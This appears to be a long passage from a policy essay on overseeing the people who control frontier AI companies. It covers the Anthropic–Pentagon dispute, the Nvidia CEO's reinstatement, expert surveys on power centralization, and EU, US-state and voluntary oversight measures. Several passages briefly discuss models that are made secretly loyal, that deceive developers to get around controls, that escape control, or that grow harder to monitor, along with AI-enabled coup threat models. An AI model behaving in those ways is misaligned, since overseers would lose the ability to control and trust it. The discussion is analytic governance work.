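In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to agree.

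Amodei refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind, because AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' dealings with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which Altman said contained similar limits.

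Many people saw Anthropic as a private firm standing up to a government that wanted unchecked power. Theorists of AI-enabled coups worry about AI systems that obey every order. Here the company, rather than its AI, refused, and the uses it ruled out are close to the ones those theorists fear most.

The department answered that it had no plans for either use, that laws and military rules already govern both, and that a supplier can't decide what the armed forces of an elected government may do. An officer in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to wonder whether a chief executive in San Francisco approves. This is a serious argument even for someone who likes Amodei's two limits, because another executive could use the same freedom to refuse a government something it badly and legitimately needs, or to demand a favour in return for supplying it.

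Each side had some check on the other. The department could buy from Anthropic's competitors, so Amodei never had the power to set terms for the whole government. For the same reason, one company's scruples can't restrain a government for long if a rival will sell it what it wants. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it because they appeared to punish the company for criticising the government in public. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the department had made under a separate law while the case over it continued.

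The judge in California objected to the punishment that went beyond ending a contract, but she didn't require the government to buy Claude. That distinction also seems right to me in principle, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's terms.

### Access to the strongest hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

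OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyberattacks on its own risk scale. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, while the version for everyone else refuses advanced hacking requests.

Restricting these models was probably safer than releasing them to everyone. Somebody had to decide who got access, and the companies knew more about the models than anyone else. But access was valuable, and the companies themselves chose who received it. A hospital or foreign bank that wasn't on Anthropic's list had to hope that its suppliers were, and had nobody to appeal to if they weren't.

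The decisions also created something like the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, though the reasons were defensible and dozens of organisations shared the access. People who care only about the threat to others can therefore welcome the restrictions, but those who object to domination will want to know who can question the list of organisations with access. No one reversed either decision, and there is no public evidence that the restrictions harmed anyone.

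### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia and return

The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* reported in July 2025 that Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for the chips AI developers need. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang ran the company for 33 years, and at times he influenced what the government allowed it to sell. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling a chip the company had designed for China. Huang lobbied for months and met Trump in the Oval Office in July. Within days, Nvidia announced that the administration was reversing its decision.

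In late October 2026 the press reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang but not related to him, was passing information to Beijing. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and rented out computing power. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China, but the company denies wrongdoing. China's foreign ministry called the report about Alice Huang "groundless speculation", and Nvidia described Jensen Huang's contacts with her as ordinary meetings with a customer, according to Yeni Şafak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. The Justice Department said in November that it had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy.

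Nvidia's directors could dismiss Huang by a simple majority, with or without a reason, as Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) explains. Even so, they were slow to act. Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO After Affair Allegations And Board Probe*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a board made up largely of his long-time investors, business partners and friends. Huang had denied an affair when colleagues questioned him. After the Financial Times reported on 6 November that the relationship was romantic, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted him at his home, and Huang admitted it. Teter then urged the hesitant directors to act. They opened an investigation on 8 November, while expressing confidence in Huang.

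Three days later, after a report alleged that Huang had also had an affair with a senior executive who reported to him, the board met to consider removing him and accepted his resignation the same day. It is uncertain whether the directors would have voted him out, and neither the press release nor the official filing gave a reason for his departure (The Vanguard USA, *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim*, 2026).

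On 17 November the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* gives both dates. Between those dates, Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and Vice President JD Vance telephoned the board. Semafor reported that Trump himself dialled into a board meeting, which he would neither confirm nor deny. He took credit for the result in a CNBC interview quoted in WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

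The directors had defensible reasons to change their minds. They had wanted to know whether Huang's return would endanger national security, and the administration assured them that it wouldn't. Many employees and investors had signed a petition for his return. Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day of the announcement, so the shareholders, to whom the directors answer, were evidently pleased. The board also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee exports and national security, and continued its investigation.

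A company can hardly refuse a government that decides which chips it may export, even if the government makes no threats. Trump conceded that the fall in the stock market had "probably" influenced him, which is a poor reason to vouch for someone's security record. He was also vouching for a man he considered a friend, while the Justice Department was still investigating. An elected president had used his influence to undo a check on a controller, without a formal procedure or published findings.

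On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged the affair, which The Irish Times reports he said lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. He told the senators that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a Chinese agent. He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, during inspections, Megaspeed seemed not to want it to look at some of the boxes.

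Senators of both parties did not believe Huang. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying about smuggling to protect his profits. She also pointed to Nvidia's pledge of $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom and to Nvidia shares that Trump apparently owned. Huang denied knowing about any such shares. Warren is a political opponent of the president, and no court has tested her accusations. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that House members who had questioned Huang and Teter separately that week thought Teter's account contradicted Huang's. It also reports that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas but did not view the company as a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

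*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether such companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". His committee could demand documents and compel witnesses, but by then Huang had been back at work for ten days. A hearing can expose a decision and perhaps lead to a law, but it can't by itself remove a chief executive.

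### How the checks performed

The table compares the decisions. The Anthropic dispute has two rows because the company and the government each made a decision that the other wanted to stop.

| Decision | Who had formal power to stop it | What stopped or reversed it | Harm to others shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's bid to control OpenAI, 2017 | The other founders | Their refusal | None |
| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Nobody outside the board | Staff and Microsoft, within five days | None |
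| OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure | The courts, among others | Nothing in Musk's case, which came too late | Undecided |
| Changes to Grok, 2025 | xAI's own managers | Public embarrassment | Yes, including antisemitic abuse |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic's board | Nothing, though the government could buy elsewhere | None |
| The government's measures against Anthropic | The courts | One court, in part | To Anthropic |
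| Restricted access to Mythos and Astra | The companies' boards | Nothing | None |
| Huang's reinstatement, 2026 | Nvidia's board | Nothing | Not established |

Formal checks had a poor record. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, but he was back within a week. Nvidia's board accepted a resignation and reversed its decision 11 days later. The clearest success was the California judge's order in favour of Anthropic, but it restrained the government, not a company. The judge in Oakland might have restrained a company but did not reach the main question.

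Informal pressure was more effective, but it didn't always favour restraint. Colleagues kept Musk from controlling OpenAI, and users shamed xAI into correcting Grok. But staff and investors also helped restore Altman and Huang, whom they thought their companies needed. If success makes a chief executive seem irreplaceable, the people around him will be least willing to check him when he has the most power. The president's intervention at Nvidia fits this pattern, since he argued that the country could not do without Huang.

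These cases can show that a particular kind of check can fail, and how, but not how often it does. Checks that work quietly seldom become news. If a board talks its chief executive out of a reckless release, no lawsuit or leaked minutes will reveal it. Undiscovered abuses don't become news either, and some of what we know about Altman's dismissal emerged only because of an unrelated dispute over money.

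These cases involve little proven harm to outsiders. Grok did produce abuse, but only briefly, and xAI removed it. Huang himself says smugglers have taken Nvidia's chips to China, but nobody has shown that he knowingly helped them or that his relationship with Alice Huang played any part. None of the cases involved a power grab. Someone who thinks only harm justifies oversight could reasonably find them unpersuasive.

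The same cases are stronger evidence on the domination and democratic grounds. Apart from the government officials, nobody who made or reversed these decisions had to answer to the public for them. Trump, who did have to answer to voters, used his influence at Nvidia to bring the chief executive back.

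## What experts and the public believe about the threat

Documented cases can't show how likely a power grab is, so some researchers have asked experts for their judgment.

### The 272-expert panel

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their own answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and seeing the reasons can clear up disagreements caused by misreading a question. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

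The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them.

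One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It was defined as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those with powerful AI, which leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Only 80 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in this risk. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

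| Risk | Severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (%) | With pragmatic measures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 | 12 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6 | 7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 | 12 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0 | 11 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 | 5 to 10 |

Power centralization came fourth, but by a margin too small to matter. The experts thought the pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. Others mentioned economies of scale in computing power and the way commercial and political power reinforce each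 other.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the pragmatic measures vague, so one expert may have imagined safety tests and another the break-up of large companies. The seven-point drop is therefore not an estimate of what any particular overseer would achieve.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

The 18% chance of catastrophe within five years covers much more than somebody using AI to take over the world. The study's definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", among other things. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover are one level lower on the scale, under "severe", so an AI-enabled coup in a single country might not count as a catastrophe.

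One expert, commenting on the separate risk of inequality and unemployment, pointed out that these levels could give odd results. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

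The experts described different threats in their written reasons. One noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, which are now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the index. Another expected large firms to use their computing power, exclusive supply deals and lawsuits to squeeze out new laboratories. A third imagined three AI companies selling personal data to a government that used it for surveillance. The first two describe market dominance, and only the third comes close to describing control of a society. Someone could agree with the first two and still think a coup extremely unlikely.

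This ambiguity makes it hard to use the estimates to decide how much to spend on oversight. In the earlier invented example, a $100 billion inspectorate was worth its cost if it cut the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. A seven-point cut would be 35 times as large. But if the catastrophe were a loss of $100 billion, the smallest loss that counts as one, a seven-point cut would be worth only $7 billion, far less than the inspectorate would cost.

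### How far the experts disagreed

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% for the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization. This interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average of 18%, and individual answers varied much more. If all 80 qualified experts answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. That much variation around 18% is possible only if some experts gave figures above 50%, and many others were probably close to zero. The 18% figure is therefore an average of widely differing estimates, and few of the experts may hold that view themselves.

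Saeri and colleagues found that experts still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds of exchanging reasons. The disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, including power centralization, than for familiar ones such as cybercrime.

All the experts, including those with no special knowledge of power centralization, could also choose the three risks that most concerned them. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% on average. The concern therefore extends beyond the specialists, although more than three quarters of the panel did not choose it.

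The panel probably leans towards people who worry about AI. Some members nominated themselves, and of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. None of this shows that the panel is wrong. People who study a danger may worry because of what they have learned, or they may have chosen to study it because they were already worried, and a survey cannot show which.

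The experts agreed more about who is exposed, reaching a consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. For most of the 24 risks, they assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, because a company that slows down to be careful bears the burden alone while everyone else shares the benefit. That is a reason to oversee companies even if decent people run them. The survey did not separate executives from their companies, so it provides little evidence about overseeing individuals.

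### The European panel

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. It was published in December 2025, but the experts answered between April and June 2024, before all the Grok incidents and the Anthropic dispute. The researchers invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were European Union policymakers, academics or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and three worked in industry.

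In the first round, 22 experts chose up to three of eight risks that AI poses to democratic societies. Twelve (55%) chose "Concentration of power to AI companies", ten chose disinformation, and nine chose discrimination. In a group this small, each person accounts for almost five percentage points, so the order could easily have been different.

The Europeans' 55% isn't directly comparable with the 23.5% of the 272 experts who chose power centralization, because the Europeans had eight options instead of 24. Picking at random would have given each option 37.5% among the Europeans and 12.5% in the larger panel. The Europeans' 55% is about one and a half times their random figure, while the larger panel's 23.5% is nearly twice its own. The European option also mentioned only companies, whereas the other covered any group that gained power through AI, which could include a government.

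Another question was about gaps in the EU's approach to AI. Again, 12 of the 22 experts chose concentration of power, but the option combined the power of the largest American AI companies with the threat of "regulatory capture by industry". Some experts may have been worried mainly about the companies' power and others about weak overseers, and these worries call for different remedies.

In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on the industry to regulate itself, and 10% agreed. The most popular remedies for concentration were public computing infrastructure, which averaged 4.42 out of 5, and stricter enforcement of competition law, which averaged 4.32. Helping Europe grow its own large AI companies averaged only 2.79. One expert doubted that a European company would be any better for citizens, since it would face the same competitive pressures as an American one.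 These remedies target dominant companies rather than heads of state.

The result on self-regulation is unsurprising, since so few people on the panel came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the panel's composition may explain why the experts ranked the danger of regulation stifling innovation last among seven emerging issues.

### Human misuse and autonomous AI

Some people who dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity worry about the people who control it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and conclusions and find where opposing arguments diverge. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

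The study found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about whether AI threatens human survival. When two guests contradicted each other, about 40% of their basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

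Eight optimistic speakers argued that AI is a tool with no will of its own, so the danger comes from people who use it for manipulation, surveillance or weapons. Seven pessimistic speakers argued that a few organisations or governments with powerful AI could control whole populations, perhaps permanently. Both groups fear what people will do with AI, so their views are closer than the labels suggest. Optimists in this study are people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity, and they can consistently believe that the people who control AI need watching. They have more reason to believe this if they think AI will do whatever it is told.

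Many of the pessimists instead feared the AI itself. Twelve speakers argued that a superintelligent AI could pursue goals of its own that leave no place for humans. If they are right, a controller is dangerous mainly because he might build something nobody can control. More obedient AI would reduce that danger, but not the danger of authoritarian control.

Some optimists also reject a premise of the scaling claim. LeCun argued on the podcast that breakthroughs spread through the industry so quickly that nobody can gain a lasting, decisive advantage. The four-month gap between the best closed and open models is some evidence for his view, at least for released models.

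The analysis also covers a dispute between Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks society will end up better and richer, while Dalio expects the gains to concentrate and the inequality to persist unless governments act. Evidence could settle who gets the gains, but not whether a change that benefits people on average is acceptable when it badly harms some of them.

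One interviewer chose all these guests, so the number of speakers who hold a view doesn't measure how common it is among experts or the public. Only a small share of the disagreements were about values, but that doesn't show that the dispute over oversight is mainly factual. Koçak and colleagues studied arguments about what AI will do to people, not about whether Altman or Amodei is entitled to decide for everyone. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about who is entitled to decide.

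### What opinion can and can't establish

Many informed experts take the threat seriously and can explain why, which gives others some reason to take it seriously too. But their opinion is much weaker evidence than a weather forecaster's opinion about tomorrow's rain. A forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right and can learn from her mistakes, while nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AI-enabled power grabs. Experts who have read the same few papers may also share the same errors, so agreement among 80 of them would be weaker evidence than agreement among 80 who had reached their views independently.

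The public has even less information about risks such as a company building a secret loyalty into its model. Even if a large majority feared this, their fear would be little evidence that it was likely. None of these three studies surveyed a representative sample of the public, so they also don't show how many people want the controllers overseen.

Three questions that sound alike would measure different things: whom people trust to decide about AI, whether a few executives have too much power, and whether government should oversee them. Someone who distrusts both Musk and the government may think executives have too much power but still oppose government oversight. People may also support oversight in general but change their minds when they learn the trade-offs. Similarly, the European experts rated new forms of public participation, such as citizen panels, 4.14 out of 5 for desirability,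 but ranked citizen participation last among five priorities for governing AI, though not by much.

What the public wants matters to the democratic case for oversight even if the public is wrong about the probabilities, because people don't lose their say in a decision by overestimating a danger. If most people wanted elected representatives to decide whether anyone may build human-level AI, that would be a reason to let the representatives decide, even if the chance of a power grab was tiny. The democratic case would be weaker if most people were happy to leave the decision to the companies, but the case based on domination would be unaffected.

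An opinion poll is a poor substitute for having a say. Respondents don't choose the question and may have thought about it for less than a minute, and nobody has to act on their answers.

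## What existing and proposed oversight can reach

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Outside AI, British banking regulators and American security agencies already supervise individuals. The table shows what each of these instruments covers, along with four safeguards that work inside a company. The last column lists the ground for oversight (threat, domination, democratic authority or public function) that best supports each one.

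| Instrument | What it reaches | Can a controller refuse or override it? | Who checks the overseer | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety measures and documents for models sold in the EU | Not lawfully, unless he leaves the EU market | EU courts | Threat |
| Illinois audit law | Whether a company follows its own safety plan | Not lawfully, but his company writes the plan and picks the auditor | State courts and legislature | Threat |
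| New York and California laws | Published safety plans and incident reports | Not lawfully, but his company writes the plan | State courts and legislatures | Threat |
| White House Accord | Safety controls and audits | Yes | Nobody | Threat |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Who runs a bank, and how carefully | Only by leaving the post | An independent tribunal | Threat, public function |
| US security clearances | Who may see classified information | An executive can do without one, and a president needs none | Mostly the agencies themselves | Threat |
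| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company shows them | Yes, if he can send them away | Whoever appoints them | Domination, if he can't |
| Boards | The chief executive's job and major decisions | Yes, if he controls the votes | Shareholders or trustees | Domination |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret decisions that staff notice | He cannot lawfully punish staff it covers | Courts | Threat, domination |
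| Published rules for models | What a model will help with | Yes, by retraining it | Usually nobody | Threat |

None of these rests mainly on democratic authority. Voters have an indirect say because elected legislatures passed the laws, but no law in the table lets the public decide whether anyone should build a general substitute for human labour.

### The European Union's powers

The EU has the strongest powers over companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

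The AI Office first used these powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

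Under the Act, developers of the most advanced models must address the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two could plausibly cover a company that slanted its assistant before an election, but the list doesn't mention abuse of power by a company's own leaders. An open letter from several campaign groups, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. An executive who had ordered staff to make a model secretly loyal to him or her would be unlikely to declare it. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the robot armies that worry people who study coups.

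Companies can appeal to the EU's courts, but draft rules of procedure would strengthen the AI Office's position. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, to a maximum of ten years, and companies would see the evidence file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Political pressure may be a bigger constraint on the EU than the courts. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

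### American laws and their definition of catastrophe

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From then on, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has followed the plan.

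California's law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also require published plans. The law firm Akerman found that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its plan. New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. They later cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same maximum penalties, and $3 million is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

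The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, has two provisions useful for overseeing controllers. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. It also requires privately or closely held developers to tell the state who owns them, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Disclosure alone doesn't restrain owners, but a regulator would need to know who they are before it could restrain them.

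All three states define a catastrophe in a way that mostly excludes a controller's misuse of his own company's AI. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Levi and colleagues write that California and New York limit their definitions to the same three kinds of conduct. A chief executive who personally directed an obedient model's cyberattack would be supplying the human oversight, so the attack would apparently not count, and a bloodless coup would not count either.

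An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has clauses that might incidentally catch a secret loyalty. A developer's plan must cover how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. The developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. These clauses would help against an executive who acted without the company's knowledge, but not against one with the authority to approve the change. The text also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and applies only to private developers, so a government laboratory would be exempt.

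The auditor in that text would have good access, including to unredacted documents. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company and would have to assess which senior people are responsible for carrying out the safety plan. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, who would check only whether the company had followed rules it largely wrote itself.

Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that went further than Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it required audits by licensed auditors every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft used the same narrow definition of catastrophe. *11 AI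 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the two representatives' FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

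Her revised version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors at this stage, so the change would make the bill more relevant to power grabs than any of the state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to it.

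The technology industry wants one national standard because differing state rules are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single federal overseer would be simpler, but if it were captured or intimidated, the whole country could be left without oversight.

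### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have no common testing method.

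Trump described the accord's approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That is accurate, because a signatory can stop keeping its promises at any time. The board committee is the part of the accord most relevant to abuse by leaders, since it could question a chief executive. But the committee would be least independent at Meta and xAI, where Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the directors.

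### Supervising bankers and people with access to secrets

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, because responsibility was so widely shared that nobody seemed to have made the bad decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires a bank to write down what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators must approve a person before she takes the job. If the bank breaks a rule in her area and regulators can show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, they can fine or ban her. She can appeal to an independent tribunal.

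The regime has been used to penalise a chief executive personally, though he kept his job. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired.

Evidence about the regime's wider effects is weak. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey could not show how bankers would have behaved without the regime. Regulators have punished few senior managers under it, which might mean it deters misconduct or cases are hard to prove. In 2025 the British government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms.

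A similar regime for AI could make one named manager responsible for changes to a model's training, another for access to unreleased models, and a third for sales to governments. The bank regulators' experience suggests the main benefit would be clarity about who is responsible. After Grok began talking about South Africa in 2025, xAI blamed an unnamed person. With a written list of responsibilities, a regulator would have known whom to question.

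American security clearances screen people before they get access to secrets. An applicant fills in a long form about her past, investigators check it, and officials decide whether her foreign contacts, debts or conduct make her too great a risk. Computers then keep checking records for new warning signs. An AI executive needs a clearance only to see classified information, so a clearance currently has no bearing on how he trains a commercial model.

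Screening is bad at finding rare offenders. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined an agency that gave lie-detector tests, which some agencies use for clearances, to 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A test accurate enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag almost 1,600 honest people. The Soviet spy Aldrich Ames passed two such tests at the Central Intelligence Agency. People who want to seize power with AI are probably even rarer among executives than spies are among intelligence officers. Rules that limit what anyone in the job can do alone don't depend on identifying the dangerous person.

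Clearances also show how an overseer can misuse power over individuals. Courts seldom question a decision to refuse a clearance, and in 2025 Trump withdrew access to classified information from several political opponents, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Biden had earlier denied Trump the intelligence briefings that former presidents usually receive. If an AI executive needed a clearance to keep his job, a president could force him out by revoking it, without proving anything in court.

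### Why the duties should belong to a post

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass a *bill of attainder*, a law that punishes an identifiable person or group without a trial. Neither could therefore pass a law to punish Musk or Altman in particular. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three government employees whom some members of Congress considered subversive. In 1965 it struck down another that made it a crime for a Communist to serve as a trade union officer.

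The Constitution sometimes allows a law about one person. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that put former president Richard Nixon's papers in government custody, because Congress had a legitimate reason to preserve them and was not punishing him. But if a law singled out Altman, he would have a strong case that his critics in Congress were simply punishing him.

The rule also has practical advantages. A duty attached to the post of chief executive applies to each successor from the first day, and legislators can pass it without agreeing on the current chief executive's character. But it can miss someone who has power without a post, such as a retired founder who keeps his votes. British banking law therefore also requires regulators' approval for anyone who acquires 10% or more of a bank. Applied to AI companies, that threshold would cover Zuckerberg, Musk, Page and Brin.

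### Evaluators, boards and rules inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. This could fix a serious weakness of annual audits, since a decision may do its damage months before anyone reviews it. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors permanently at each power plant, and limit how long each inspector stays so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. But nuclear inspectors work for the government, while evaluators invited by an AI company can see only what it shows them. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November, Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from the published version.

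Evaluators would address the concern about domination only if the company could not dismiss them, limit their access or stop them from reporting to someone with the power to act.

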